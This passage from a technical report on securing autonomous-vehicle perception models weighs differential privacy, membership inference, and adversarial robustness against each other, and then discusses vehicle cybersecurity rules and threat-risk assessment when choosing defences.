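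These limits hold against any attacker, including one who knows every other image in the training set, and real attacks may fall well short of them. Park and Kang trained a detector with a little noise, and their attack's accuracy fell from 71% to 50%, no better than guessing, while the detector's mAP dropped from 74.3 to 67.3. The formal budget was ε = 387 million, so the guarantee was worthless. The noise also lowered the detector's score on its own training images from 90.3 to 78.5, so the attack probably failed because the detector had memorised less. The result is encouraging, but the attack wasn't adapted to the noisy model.

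### An image, a person or a drive

The guarantee covers whatever differs between the two datasets D and D′. If they differ in one image, it protects a pedestrian who appears in only one image, but at 12 frames a second, a pedestrian who stays in view for two seconds appears in 24.

For someone who appears in k images, the budget grows to k × ε, and δ also grows. The table gives the highest possible hit rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, ignoring δ.

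| ε per image | Limit for one image | ε for a person in 20 images | Limit for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11% | 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.25 | 0.13% | 5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 20 | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 60 | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 160 | over 99.99% |

A privacy budget (ε) of 1 per image is strict by current standards, but it guarantees almost nothing to a person who appears in 20 images, because that person's total budget is 20. Reducing the total to 1 requires 0.05 per image. For a single noisy release, the noise is inversely proportional to ε, so this takes about 20 times as much.

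The team could instead clip the combined gradient of all the images of one person. But to find out which images show the same person, it would have to run the kind of recognition software that anonymisation is supposed to defeat. Clipping the combined gradient of each drive is easier, because the recordings are already sorted by drive. This protects a pedestrian whom the company filmed on one drive, but not someone who walks to work along a street that the test cars use every morning. It also leaves far fewer clipped gradients to average out the noise. If 100,000 images come from 1,000 drives, the team has only 1,000 clipped gradients per pass.

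### Accuracy on street scenes

Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping*, protected a unit smaller than an image, assuming that the private part is a small rectangle, such as a face or a number plate. Training usually uses a random crop of each image, and a crop that misses the rectangle can't reveal it.

In their Cityscapes runs, the images were 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, the crops were 505 pixels square and the private patch was 10 pixels square. By their formula, a crop touches a patch near the centre with probability (514/1,544) × (514/520), or 33%. This cuts the chance that a step uses the patch from 6.7% to 2.2%, and the ε for a step from 0.11 to 0.04. The training algorithm doesn't change, but the new calculation gives a smaller ε for the same noise, so the team can add less noise for the same ε.

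Durmaz and colleagues tested two networks, DeepLabV3+ and PSPNet, that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The score, mIoU, measures how well the labelled areas overlap the true ones, averaged over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Privacy budgets ran from 5 to 100. The results are reported as gains relative to ordinary private training. Since no score can exceed 100, each gain implies a maximum possible score for ordinary private training, shown in the last column.

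| Network and dataset | Average gain in mIoU, ε from 5 to 100 | Gain at ε ≈ 5 | Ceiling on ordinary private training at ε ≈ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | over 40% | 81% | 55 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | over 110% | 330% | 23 |
| PSPNet, A2D2 | 18% | 23% | 81 |

The 330% gain was possible only because ordinary private training left PSPNet with a score of 23 or lower, too low for use in a car. The actual score must have been below 23, since that figure assumes the improved network labelled street scenes perfectly. Training was also unstable, and one of four DeepLabV3+ runs on A2D2, a larger driving dataset, made no progress.

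Most of the budgets tested were also too large to guarantee much privacy. At ε = 5, the limit on the hit rate is 15%, and above about ε = 7 it is close to 100%. The experiment set δ to one divided by the number of training images, a level at which the definition would allow a random training image to be published.

The 10-pixel patch is the weakest assumption. With the camera described in the previous section, a face fits into 10 pixels only beyond about 29 m, and Durmaz and colleagues warn that their guarantee is too optimistic if the private region is larger than assumed. Using a larger patch carries only a small penalty here. The same formula gives a 40% chance that the crop touches a patch 120 pixels square, which would hold a whole pedestrian about 27 m away, compared with 33% for the 10-pixel patch. The larger patch is therefore the better choice, though it would still protect only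 one appearance in one image.

Batch normalisation, a standard component of vision networks, mixes information from different images, so private training also rules it out. A team that uses it has to change its network.

### Starting from public images

Engineers can recover much of the lost accuracy by first training the network on public images without noise, then fine-tuning it with differential privacy, so that it has less to learn from noisy gradients. If the team also fine-tunes only 1% of the 25 million weights, the length of the noise falls from 5,000 × C to 500 × C.

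Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, measured the gain on chest X-rays and photographs of retinas, where privacy matters more than in the usual benchmarks. The table gives results for one type of network, with and without pretraining on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Scores are AUROC percentages, where 50 is no better than guessing.

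| Images and starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, from scratch | 76.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained | 78.5 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Retinas, from scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Retinas, pretrained | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

At ε = 3, pretraining added 22.7 points on retinal images but only 1.6 on X-rays. Mokhtari and colleagues also found that several techniques that worked well on CIFAR-10 didn't consistently help on medical images. A driving team therefore can't assume that a published gain on ordinary photographs will carry over to its task.

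The gap can be larger in tasks that need precise positions. *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation*, presented at CVPR 2026, tested networks that locate joints such as knees and wrists. With standard private training at ε = 0.8, a network pretrained on COCO located 78.2% of joints correctly, compared with 12.7% for one trained from scratch. Raising the clipping limit C from 0.01 to 1 reduced the pretrained network's score to 12.5%.

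The paper's best method scored 82.5% at ε = 0.2, but its privacy guarantee is weaker because it treats a blurred copy of each training image as public, and blurred images can still identify people. It scored slightly lower, 81.9%, with a looser privacy budget of ε = 0.8, which suggests that the network learned mainly from the unprotected blurred copies.

The privacy guarantee doesn't cover people who appear in the pretraining data, such as COCO or public driving datasets. Mokhtari and colleagues add that legal or ethical reasons may rule out large uncurated public datasets. For a street-scene model, pretraining on simulated images raises the fewest of these problems, though the images look less like real roads.

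### Clipping and unusual road users

Clipping shrinks large gradients most, and these come from images the network gets badly wrong. Late in training, those images tend to show things the network has rarely seen.

Suppose a batch contains 99 images of ordinary pedestrians, whose gradients each have length 0.5 and all point the same way, and one image of a wheelchair user, whose gradient has length 10 and points in another direction. Without clipping, the wheelchair user accounts for 10 of a combined length of 59.5, or 17%. Clipping with C = 1 leaves the ordinary gradients unchanged but shrinks the wheelchair user's to 1, or 2% of the total. With σ = 1, the noise in that direction is typically about as large as the wheelchair user's clipped gradient. The ordinary pedestrians' combined gradient is almost 50 times larger than the noise.

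Raising the clipping limit to 10 would preserve the wheelchair user's gradient, but it would also raise the noise tenfold. Better settings can reduce the damage. Rehn and colleagues found that the common practice of using one clipping limit for every task especially harms difficult examples and the classes they dominate. They recommend a higher limit and smaller batches when the privacy budget is tight. Their tests used scenes, plants and everyday objects, so a driving team would have to repeat the tuning on road users.

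No privacy setting removes the conflict between protecting individuals and learning from rare cases, because a model that learned a lot from one person's image would break the guarantee. If only a few wheelchair users appear in the training data, differential privacy prevents the model from learning much from them. The team needs images of more wheelchair users, since more frames of the same few people would not solve the problem. It can also train without noise on images of volunteers who consent.

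The damage would barely show in an overall score. If wheelchair users make up 0.2% of labelled pedestrians, a model could miss all of them and lose only 0.2 percentage points of pedestrian recall. A team that uses private training should therefore test unusual road users separately, including children, people on crutches and riders of cargo bikes, and compare each result with that of a model trained without noise.

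### Cheaper ways to reduce leakage

**Restricting outputs** blocks the attack on detectors as Park and Kang designed it, because the attack needs the raw candidates and their scores. The restriction barely reduces accuracy, but it doesn't help once a thief has the weights. It is still worth applying to any service through which partners query the model.

**Less memorisation** reduces leakage even from a stolen model. In the SSD experiments, adding colour changes, random crops and enlargements to the mirrored training images raised mAP on new images from 59.3 to 74.3 and cut the attack's accuracy from 90% to 71%. Training for half as long cut the attack's accuracy to 68% and lowered mAP by 0.4 points. Most teams already use such image variations to improve accuracy, so they get this protection without extra work, but it carries no guarantee.

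**A leakage audit** measures how much the trained model still reveals. The strongest known attack, LiRA, compares the model's error on an image with the errors of many similar models, some trained on that image and some not. Dodd and colleagues used 64 extra models per test on image classifiers, which would take far too much computation for a full perception model. They found an estimate that takes less computation, for a developer who has both the training images and some held-out ones. The developer picks an error level that almost no training image exceeds, then counts the share of held-out images that exceed it. When images like these are in the training set, training pushes their error down, and LiRA identifies them most easily.

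The estimate came within about 3.6 percentage points of LiRA's hit rate, on average, across ten types of image classifier and four datasets. That is accurate enough to compare two training runs or catch a model with a 20% hit rate, but too coarse to confirm a rate near 0.27%, the limit for ε = 1. Nobody has published this estimate for object detectors, whose errors combine positions and classes, so a team should first check it against a real attack on a small detector.

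**Removing repeated data** has mixed effects. Dodd and colleagues explain that when a training set contains many near-identical images, adding one more barely changes the model, so an attacker can hardly tell whether that image was included. But the model may still have memorised the scene and the person in it. Under private training at ε = 1 per image, thinning 20 consecutive frames to two cuts the privacy budget for a person in those frames from 20 to 2. However, it may also make it easier for an attacker to tell that each remaining frame was in the training set.

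An audit can miss this kind of leak if the team holds out random frames. Frame 11 of a drive looks almost the same as frame 10, so the model does well on both even if it trained on only one, and the audit shows little leakage. To find out whether the model has memorised people and places, the team should hold out whole drives on streets that don't appear in the training set.

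## How protection against deception and protection of privacy interfere

Adversarial training makes a model harder to deceive, but it can also make the model memorise more of its training images. Private training limits what a model reveals about those images, but it can leave the model easier to deceive. A team that wants both protections has to test them together, because results for each one alone don't hold when the two are combined.

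### Steady answers around training images

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer for every permitted change to a training image. The model can do this by learning what cars look like in general, or by memorising the answer for each training image and its altered versions, which helps only with those images. Networks do some of both, so an attacker can try to identify training images by looking for images on which the model's answers are unusually steady.

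*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) gave the first clear evidence that protecting a model against deception can weaken privacy. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier was right on 96.1% of training images after an attack had altered them, but on only 46.6% of new images altered in the same way. An attacker can therefore alter an image and guess that it was in the training set if the model still classifies it correctly. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the two rates, 49.5 percentage points, compared with zero for random guessing.

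For an ordinary network, the same test on unaltered photographs has an advantage of only 5 points. Song and colleagues used a slightly better test, which flags a photograph as a training image when the model's confidence in the right answer is above a threshold. Its advantage was 51.3 points for the adversarially trained network and 14.9 for the ordinary one. Nearly all of the leak from the adversarially trained network therefore comes from the gap between its robust accuracy on training images and on new ones.

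They also retrained both networks with a few images left out, checking 60 images in all. Leaving out an image changed the robust network's confidence on that image more than it changed the ordinary network's.

### Six defences and their leaks

Three of the six defences tested were forms of adversarial training, including TRADES. The other three were verified defences, which train the network on a provable upper limit of the loss under attack. The table gives the attacker's advantage in points for the strongest simple attack on each network.

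| Dataset | No defence | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | Verified defence that leaked most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 11.7 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 52.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2 | 29.0 | 17.7 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9 | 51.3 | 34.2 | not tested |

The headline figure, an advantage 4.5 times that on an undefended model, comes from the verified defence on Yale Face. That dataset has only 1,900 training images of 38 people, so a network can easily memorise it.

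On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, networks trained with verified defences leaked less about their training data than an undefended network. They had learned the training images poorly, classifying fewer than 90% of them correctly, so there was little memorisation to exploit. One of these defences, trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, a subset small enough for it to fit, leaked more than an ordinary network. Gupta and Passerone's review of vehicle security describes the conflict as a broad trade-off that also holds for certified defences, but the Fashion-MNIST results don't support a rule that general.

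The choice of adversarial training method matters as much as the choice to use adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had nearly the same robust accuracy as standard adversarial training (46.5% and 46.6%), but the attacker's advantage was a third smaller. Altering only half of the training images had a similar effect, with 43.2% robust accuracy and an advantage of 34.4 points. On Fashion-MNIST, an extra training term that makes the network's outputs on clean and altered images more similar raised robust accuracy from 68.1% to 78.7% and cut the advantage from 29.0 to 3.0 points, though clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The same term helped on Yale Face, but the attacker's advantage was still more than twice as large as on the undefended network. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is fundamental.

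### More training data

More training data reduces how much a model leaks about which examples it was trained on. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved this for an artificial problem with two overlapping classes, where the gap between the loss on training data and on new data shrinks to zero as the training set grows. But when the alterations to the inputs are small, the gap shrinks more slowly under adversarial training.

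For one setting in the paper, where each feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the formulas give a gap 3.6 times as large for the robust model as for the standard one with 4 training examples, and about 400 times as large with 16. The robust model's own gap falls to a seventh of its size over the same range. A multiple such as 4.5 can therefore rise while the actual leak falls, so it is a poor basis for a decision.

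Hayes also found two cases in which adversarial training leaked less than ordinary training. One, in the artificial problem, needs alterations big enough to turn an example of one class into a typical example of the other, so it has no practical use. The other was CIFAR-10 with only 200 to 500 training images, far fewer than any driving company would use.

### Reconstruction and theft

Adversarial training may help attackers reconstruct training data as well as carry out membership inference. *Robust* features, such as the outline of a face, are the ones a person would recognise if an attacker reconstructed them from the model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a finding from earlier the same year that, across three defences against reconstruction, clean and robust accuracy together predicted almost perfectly how well attackers could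 reconstruct training data. The theory behind that finding didn't cover adversarial training, and a stronger attack could reveal more leakage than was measured.

Adversarial training may also make a model easier to steal. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which attacks that copy a model through its outputs often worked better on adversarially trained models.

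### Adding private training to adversarial training

In *DeMem* (2024, revised 2025), Luo and Li used LiRA, the strong membership attack described in the previous section, and measured its hit rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Their method, also called DeMem, penalises differences in loss between the images in a batch, because images with high loss tend to be the ones a network memorises.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Hit rate, CIFAR-10 | Hit rate, CIFAR-100 |
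|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 81.3% | 36.0% | 20.3% | 67.2% |
| The same with DeMem | 80.1% | 35.0% | 12.4% | 64.7% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 44.4% | 12.1% | 52.6% |
| TRADES with DeMem | 80.8% | 42.9% | 8.5% | 47.8% |
| Standard adversarial training with private training | 38.6% | 23.9% | not reported | not reported |

A hit rate of 20.3% is serious. If an attacker has 10,000 photographs and 100 of them were in the training set, the attack flags about 20 of those 100 and about 10 of the others, so about two-thirds of the flagged photographs are from the training set. The tables don't include an undefended network, so they can't be used to work out how much of this leak adversarial training caused.

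DeMem reduced the privacy leak on CIFAR-10 by more than a third and lowered clean and robust accuracy by about one point each, but it barely helped on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Because DeMem targets unusual images, average scores could hide a loss on them, so a driving team would have to check its results on rare road users.

Adding private training cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.34% to 38.64% and robust accuracy from 35.96% to 23.94%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 50.87% to 20.35% according to the paper's abstract but to 31.27% according to its table, and either drop would rule the model out.

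The noise was also too weak to give a useful guarantee. With a noise multiplier σ of 0.05 and a clipping limit C of 10, each number in the summed gradient received noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. One image can shift the sum by up to 10, which is 20 standard deviations. For one step that uses the image, ε is about 280, and even an ε of 8 guarantees almost nothing. With C = 0.5 and σ = 1, the noise would be the same size, but an image could shift the sum by only one standard deviation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that badly chosen settings ruin a model, but weaker evidence about private adversarial training in general.

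Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, used a more meaningful privacy budget of ε = 3 on CIFAR-10. In each training step they replaced every image with one altered copy, then clipped the gradients and added noise as in standard private training. With adversarial training alone, a small network scored 66.0% on clean images and 33.7% under attack. Adding private training lowered these scores to 43.1% and 24.4%. With private training alone, the network scored 54.6% on clean images, so combining the defences reduced clean accuracy more than either did alone.

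Membership inference against the combined model was right about 50 to 52% of the time, close to guessing, but the attack was a simple confidence threshold, much weaker than LiRA. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) cites a proof that ε limits an attacker's advantage to e^ε − 1. This limit passes 100% at about ε = 0.7, so it guarantees nothing at ε = 3. The limit on the attacker's hit rate at 0.1% false positives is more useful, because at ε = 3 it is about 2%, a tenth of the rate Luo and Li measured without private training.

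Thakkar and colleagues say that the formal privacy guarantee still needs rigorous analysis, because the altered copies are made without noise. This is probably a smaller problem than it sounds. If the software alters each image separately, the copy depends only on that image and the current weights, so one person's image still affects only one clipped gradient. This would not hold if the team made several copies of an image and clipped each copy's gradient separately.

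### Does private training weaken robustness?

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, argue that private training makes a network easier to deceive. The noise added during training accumulates over many steps and leaves random values in the weights. An attacker can choose the sign of each small change in the image to match the sign of the weight it is multiplied by, so that all the effects add up. Suppose a neuron takes 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight carries leftover noise of typical size 0.01. Changing every input by 4/255 in the worst direction moves the neuron's total by about 0.39, while random changes of the same size would typically move it by 0.009.

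Their theorem puts an upper limit on the loss under attack, and part of that limit grows with the noise and with the square root of the number of training steps. The actual loss need not grow with the limit, so the theorem makes the harm plausible but doesn't prove it. In their experiment with real images, a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 scored 58% on clean images and 3% under attack. The 3% score is weak evidence that private training did the harm, because ordinary networks do as badly. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 experiments scored 0% under a stronger attack.

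Zhang and Bu (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, reached the opposite result, also without adversarial training:

| | Xu and Chen | Zhang and Bu |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Features learned from public ImageNet photographs |
| Privacy budget | ε = 3 | ε = 2 |
| Clipping limit and learning rate | Fixed limit, several learning rates | Both chosen for robust accuracy |
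| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 58% | 89.9% |
| Robust accuracy, changes up to 4/255 | 3% | 68.9% |

Much of the difference comes from pretraining on public images, and the rest comes from the training settings. With settings chosen in earlier work for clean accuracy, the same pretrained network at the same ε scored 92.9% on clean images and 0.16% under attack. In another experiment, raising the learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 increased clean accuracy by 3.3 points but cut robust accuracy from 81.0% to 27.0%. A team that tunes private training only for clean accuracy could lose most of the model's robustness without noticing.

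Zhang and Bu attribute the benefit partly to clipping. In their simplified two-class problem, images from the more spread-out class produce larger gradients under ordinary training, which moves the boundary between the classes towards the position that is best for clean accuracy. Clipping gives every image equal influence, which can leave the boundary nearer the position that is best under attack. The proof covers a classifier that learns a single number, so it doesn't establish what happens in a large network.

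The private model's advantage over the non-private one is smaller than it looks. Against changes of up to 4/255, the private model scored 68.9% and the non-private one 53.6%, but the researchers had tuned both against changes of up to 2/255, where they scored 81.1% and 79.8%. All the attacks used gradients, so other attacks might do better. Trying many settings on the same private images also adds privacy loss that the ε of a single run doesn't include.

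Private training doesn't have to reduce robustness, but it can't replace adversarial training. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the accuracy of both private and ordinary networks fell to about 1% under changes of up to 2/255, although the networks weren't carefully tuned.

Pretraining on public images helps less when they differ from the private ones. Xu and Chen pretrained a network on upright CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Clean accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 37% at 67.5 degrees. Street images from a wide-angle camera differ from internet photographs in other ways, so a driving team has to measure how much its own pretraining helps.

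### The claim that one goal must give way

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, argue that no system can have robustness, privacy and efficiency together against worst-case attackers. By robustness they mean resistance to poisoned data and malicious participants, not to stickers on signs. For a fleet whose vehicles train a shared model by sending updates to a server, the argument runs as follows:

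1. The vehicles trust nobody with their data, so each adds noise to its own update before sending it.
2. An unknown share η of the vehicles may send anything at all.
3. Any method of averaging the updates then has an error of at least roughly η/ε² + d/(ε²n) + ηG². Here n is the number of vehicles, d is the number of weights, and G² measures how much honest vehicles' updates differ.
4. The known methods that reach this minimum are too slow for large networks. One takes time that grows exponentially with the number of malicious participants, and researchers tested it with 7 participants and 69 weights. A faster one still takes time proportional to d³.
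5. Designers therefore have to give up some accuracy under attack, some privacy or some speed.

The third step is a theorem, but it covers only averaging, which is one part of training. The fourth describes existing methods, so it doesn't rule out a faster one. The claim that the three goals can't all be achieved together therefore rests partly on proof and partly on observation.

If 10,000 vehicles train a network with 25 million weights, d/n in the formula is 2,500, while η can't exceed 1. Ignoring constants, making every vehicle add its own noise therefore increases the error far more than combining that noise with protection against malicious vehicles does.

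Relaxing the first premise removes most of that penalty. If the vehicles trust the server, it can add noise once to the total instead of receiving noise from every vehicle, which cuts the variance of the noise in the average by a factor of n. A trusted intermediary that shuffles the updates has a similar effect. Encryption can also hide individual updates, but in one test, combining encrypted updates from nine participants for a network of 713,000 weights took more than two minutes. Allouah and colleagues recommend such compromises, provided designers state which premise they have relaxed.

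A company that trains on its own servers with footage it recorded has already relaxed the first two premises, because it holds the raw data and an attacker has to get doctored images past its checks instead of sending arbitrary updates. The impossibility argument therefore doesn't rule out combining private training with protection against poisoning, although the company still has to trust its own staff and servers.

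Nobody has proved a comparable limit for adversarial examples, where Luo and Li note that the evidence for a conflict with privacy is empirical. This conflict is also weaker against realistic attackers, because the extra leakage, like the rest, matters mainly if someone has the weights.

### From small photographs to street scenes

These experiments on real images all used classifiers, mostly on pictures 32 pixels wide with one object each. A driving team still has good reason to expect a detector to leak more if its robust accuracy is much higher on training images than on new ones, because that mechanism doesn't depend on image size. But the experiments don't show how large the leak will be.

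Hayes found that more data reduces the leak, but street footage is more repetitive than CIFAR-10, so the reduction may be smaller than the number of frames would imply. The leak also varies by class. The strongest attack on the robust CIFAR-10 network was right 68.9% of the time for cars and 90.6% for cats, so an average over all road users could hide a larger leak for pedestrians.

Small objects may be especially vulnerable to attack. Xu and Chen added borders to images of handwritten digits and shrank them back to the original size, so that each digit filled less of the image. As the borders grew from 0% to 62% of the image, the accuracy of a privately trained network fell only from 97% to 94% on clean images, but from 95% to 20% under attack. A distant pedestrian also fills a small part of the frame. The published results don't include a network trained without privacy protection, so private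 training may not be the cause, but a team should still report accuracy under attack by object size.

These experiments also made slight changes to whole images, while the threat on the road is a sticker or a printed pattern. Training on images with such patches might cause less memorisation, because most of each image stays unchanged, or more, if the network learns to rely on the unpatched background of each scene. None of these studies tested the effect of patch training on memorisation.

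A team can test whether patch training increases the privacy leak by training a small detector on the same drives with and without it, then comparing membership attacks on both. The test should use whole held-out drives and include patched images, because attacks using altered images usually detected more leakage from robust classifiers. The team should also save copies of the model during training. On CIFAR-10, Thakkar and colleagues found that the leak from adversarial training kept growing, but exceeded that of an undefended network only after about 100 passes through the data, so stopping earlier might avoid much of it.

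## Choosing a set of defences before launch

A team that has run these measurements on its own data usually has several versions of the perception model, none best at everything. One may resist adversarial patches but miss more pedestrians on ordinary roads, while another may leak less about its training data but detect distant cars less reliably. The law rules out some combinations of defences, and the team has to choose among the rest without knowing how often anyone will attack its vehicles.

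### The rules in December 2026

UN Regulation 155 (R155) is the binding law on vehicle cybersecurity in the EU and Great Britain. The EU made it mandatory through its 2019 vehicle safety regulation, as IGARR's *Adoption of cybersecurity rules for L-category vehicles* (2025) explains. In Great Britain it has applied to new vehicle types since 1 June 2026, the date given in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

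Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. To get the approval, it must assess the risks exhaustively, protect the vehicle against those it finds and test the protections. The approval authority then tests some of the protections itself, focusing on the highest risks, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped any of its steps.

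An annex lists the threats that every assessment must consider. Many of them concern hardening, such as stolen signing keys, software altered before the update process begins, forgotten debug ports and supplied parts engineered to allow an attack. The list doesn't mention adversarial examples or machine-learning models. The closest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the data a sensor collects. The example given for data manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

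It is debatable whether R155 covers adversarial patches, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker touches none of them. But manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and a patch that can make a vehicle drive through a junction without stopping is surely relevant. An authority has clear grounds to refuse approval if a manufacturer ignored a listed threat, but weaker grounds if it left out patches. A manufacturer that includes patches in its assessment must protect against them and test the protection, which gives a careless company a reason to leave them out.

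UN Regulation 156 covers software updates, including new weights. Several voluntary standards help a company meet these rules or support its safety claims. UN Regulation 155 maps closely to one of them, ISO/SAE 21434, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

| Rule or standard | Status | What it asks for | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R155 | Binding where countries apply it | Risk assessment, protections, tests, yearly reports | Not named, though interference with sensors is |
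| R156 | Binding where countries apply it | Controlled software updates | Concerns updates, not camera inputs |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Threat analysis and risk assessment | The team draws up its own list of attacks |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Safety when nothing is broken but the system performs too poorly | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety evidence for AI components and their data | Sets no pass mark for resistance |
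| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A documented safety argument for an autonomous product | Sets no pass mark for resistance |
| EU AI Act | Reaches vehicles indirectly | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Names adversarial examples, poisoning and confidentiality attacks |

The same perception error can fall under ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434, depending on its cause. ISO 21448 applies if a striped fence confuses a stereo camera, and ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone projects the same stripes on purpose. One group should therefore handle both cases.

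The AI Act is the most explicit of these rules about attacks on models, but its high-risk requirements don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, explain that the requirements have to be introduced through later acts under the EU's vehicle legislation. They also point out that the Act's term "safety component" is unclear for a self-driving vehicle. EU machinery law uses the term for something the product can run without, such as an emergency stop, but nearly every part of a self-driving vehicle that matters for safety is also needed for it to drive. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so dates in older guides may be wrong.

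Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on automated driving, on 24 June. A matching draft regulation, No. 185, is meant for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections to the draft, which can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

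A UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, whereas a global technical regulation is a template that each country may choose to use, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft, says that the residual risk must be below an "unreasonable" level but that the text sets no numerical performance requirements. Draft guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply the human benchmark and does not presume that any approach is better than the others.

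The United States has no federal safety standard specific to automated driving, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road. The October proposal described in Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) covers lights and manual controls. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*), and cars built without a pedal would have only their own fallback.

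None of this tells the team how many pedestrians its model may miss or how many patches it must withstand.

### Threat analysis and risk assessment

ISO/SAE 21434 supplies a method for ranking threats. Applied to a printed pattern on a stop sign, it works roughly like this:

1. Identify what needs protecting, here the correct detection of signs.
2. Describe the harm and rate it for safety, money, operation and privacy. A vehicle that crosses a junction without stopping could kill someone, so the safety rating is "severe", the highest of four levels.
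3. Trace the attacker's path: copy the weights from a vehicle, optimise a pattern against them, print it and stick it on the sign.
4. Rate how feasible the path is, considering the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The first attacker needs weeks of expert work and secret weights, but only a printer and a public road after that. "Medium" is a fair rating.
5. Combine harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. On a typical matrix, severe harm and medium feasibility give 4.
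6. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk, and record the reasons for sharing or retaining it.

If somebody posts the pattern online, the next attacker needs neither expertise nor the model's weights. Feasibility rises to "high" and the risk value to 5, although nothing in the vehicle has changed. Membership inference would have a much lower risk value for a typical street dataset, since the attacker learns little. That ranking is a good reason to defend against deception before adding formal privacy guarantees.

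The method rates how easy an attack is, which the team can estimate, so the team doesn't need to know how often attacks happen. But because the rating leaves out frequency, a risk value of 4 can't be converted into a number of injuries and compared with a rise in ordinary misses. The scale also barely reflects fleet size, because one death at one junction is already "severe".

### One score or fixed minimums

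One way to choose a set of defences is to set minimum requirements, discard any candidate that fails one, and choose the remaining candidate that best resists attack. Some teams would instead combine everything into one weighted score and pick the highest.

A single score is useful because the goals compete, and it allows a large gain on one to outweigh a tiny loss on another. The score needs a common unit, and the most defensible is expected harm to people, which measures an ordinary missed detection and one under attack by the same standard.

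Suppose a fleet meets pedestrians 10 million times a year and people attack it 100 times. Every figure in this example is hypothetical.

| | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pedestrians missed on ordinary roads | 0.10% | 0.15% | |
| Pedestrians missed in a year | 10,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 more |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 80% | 20% | |
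| Successful attacks in a year | 80 | 20 | 60 fewer |

Adversarial training causes about 83 extra misses for each attack it stops. It breaks even when the number of attacks A satisfies

A × (0.80 − 0.20) = 10,000,000 × (0.0015 − 0.0010),

which gives about 8,300 attacks a year. On these figures the team should leave it out, unless it expects more than 80 times as many attacks. However, the calculation depends on several premises that don't hold well.

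### Testing the premises

Nobody knows the attack rate. In 2021, Dede and colleagues wrote that evidence of attacks on vehicle AI was limited to theory and controlled experiments, and warned that wider deployment could change that quickly. A pilot can help a little by setting an upper limit. If test vehicles meet pedestrians 100,000 times without an attack, the 3/n rule gives a limit of about 3 in 100,000, or 300 attacks a year for the whole fleet, which is far below 8,300. But the pilot counts only attacks that someone noticed, and people who ignore a few test cars may start attacking when there are thousands of vehicles.

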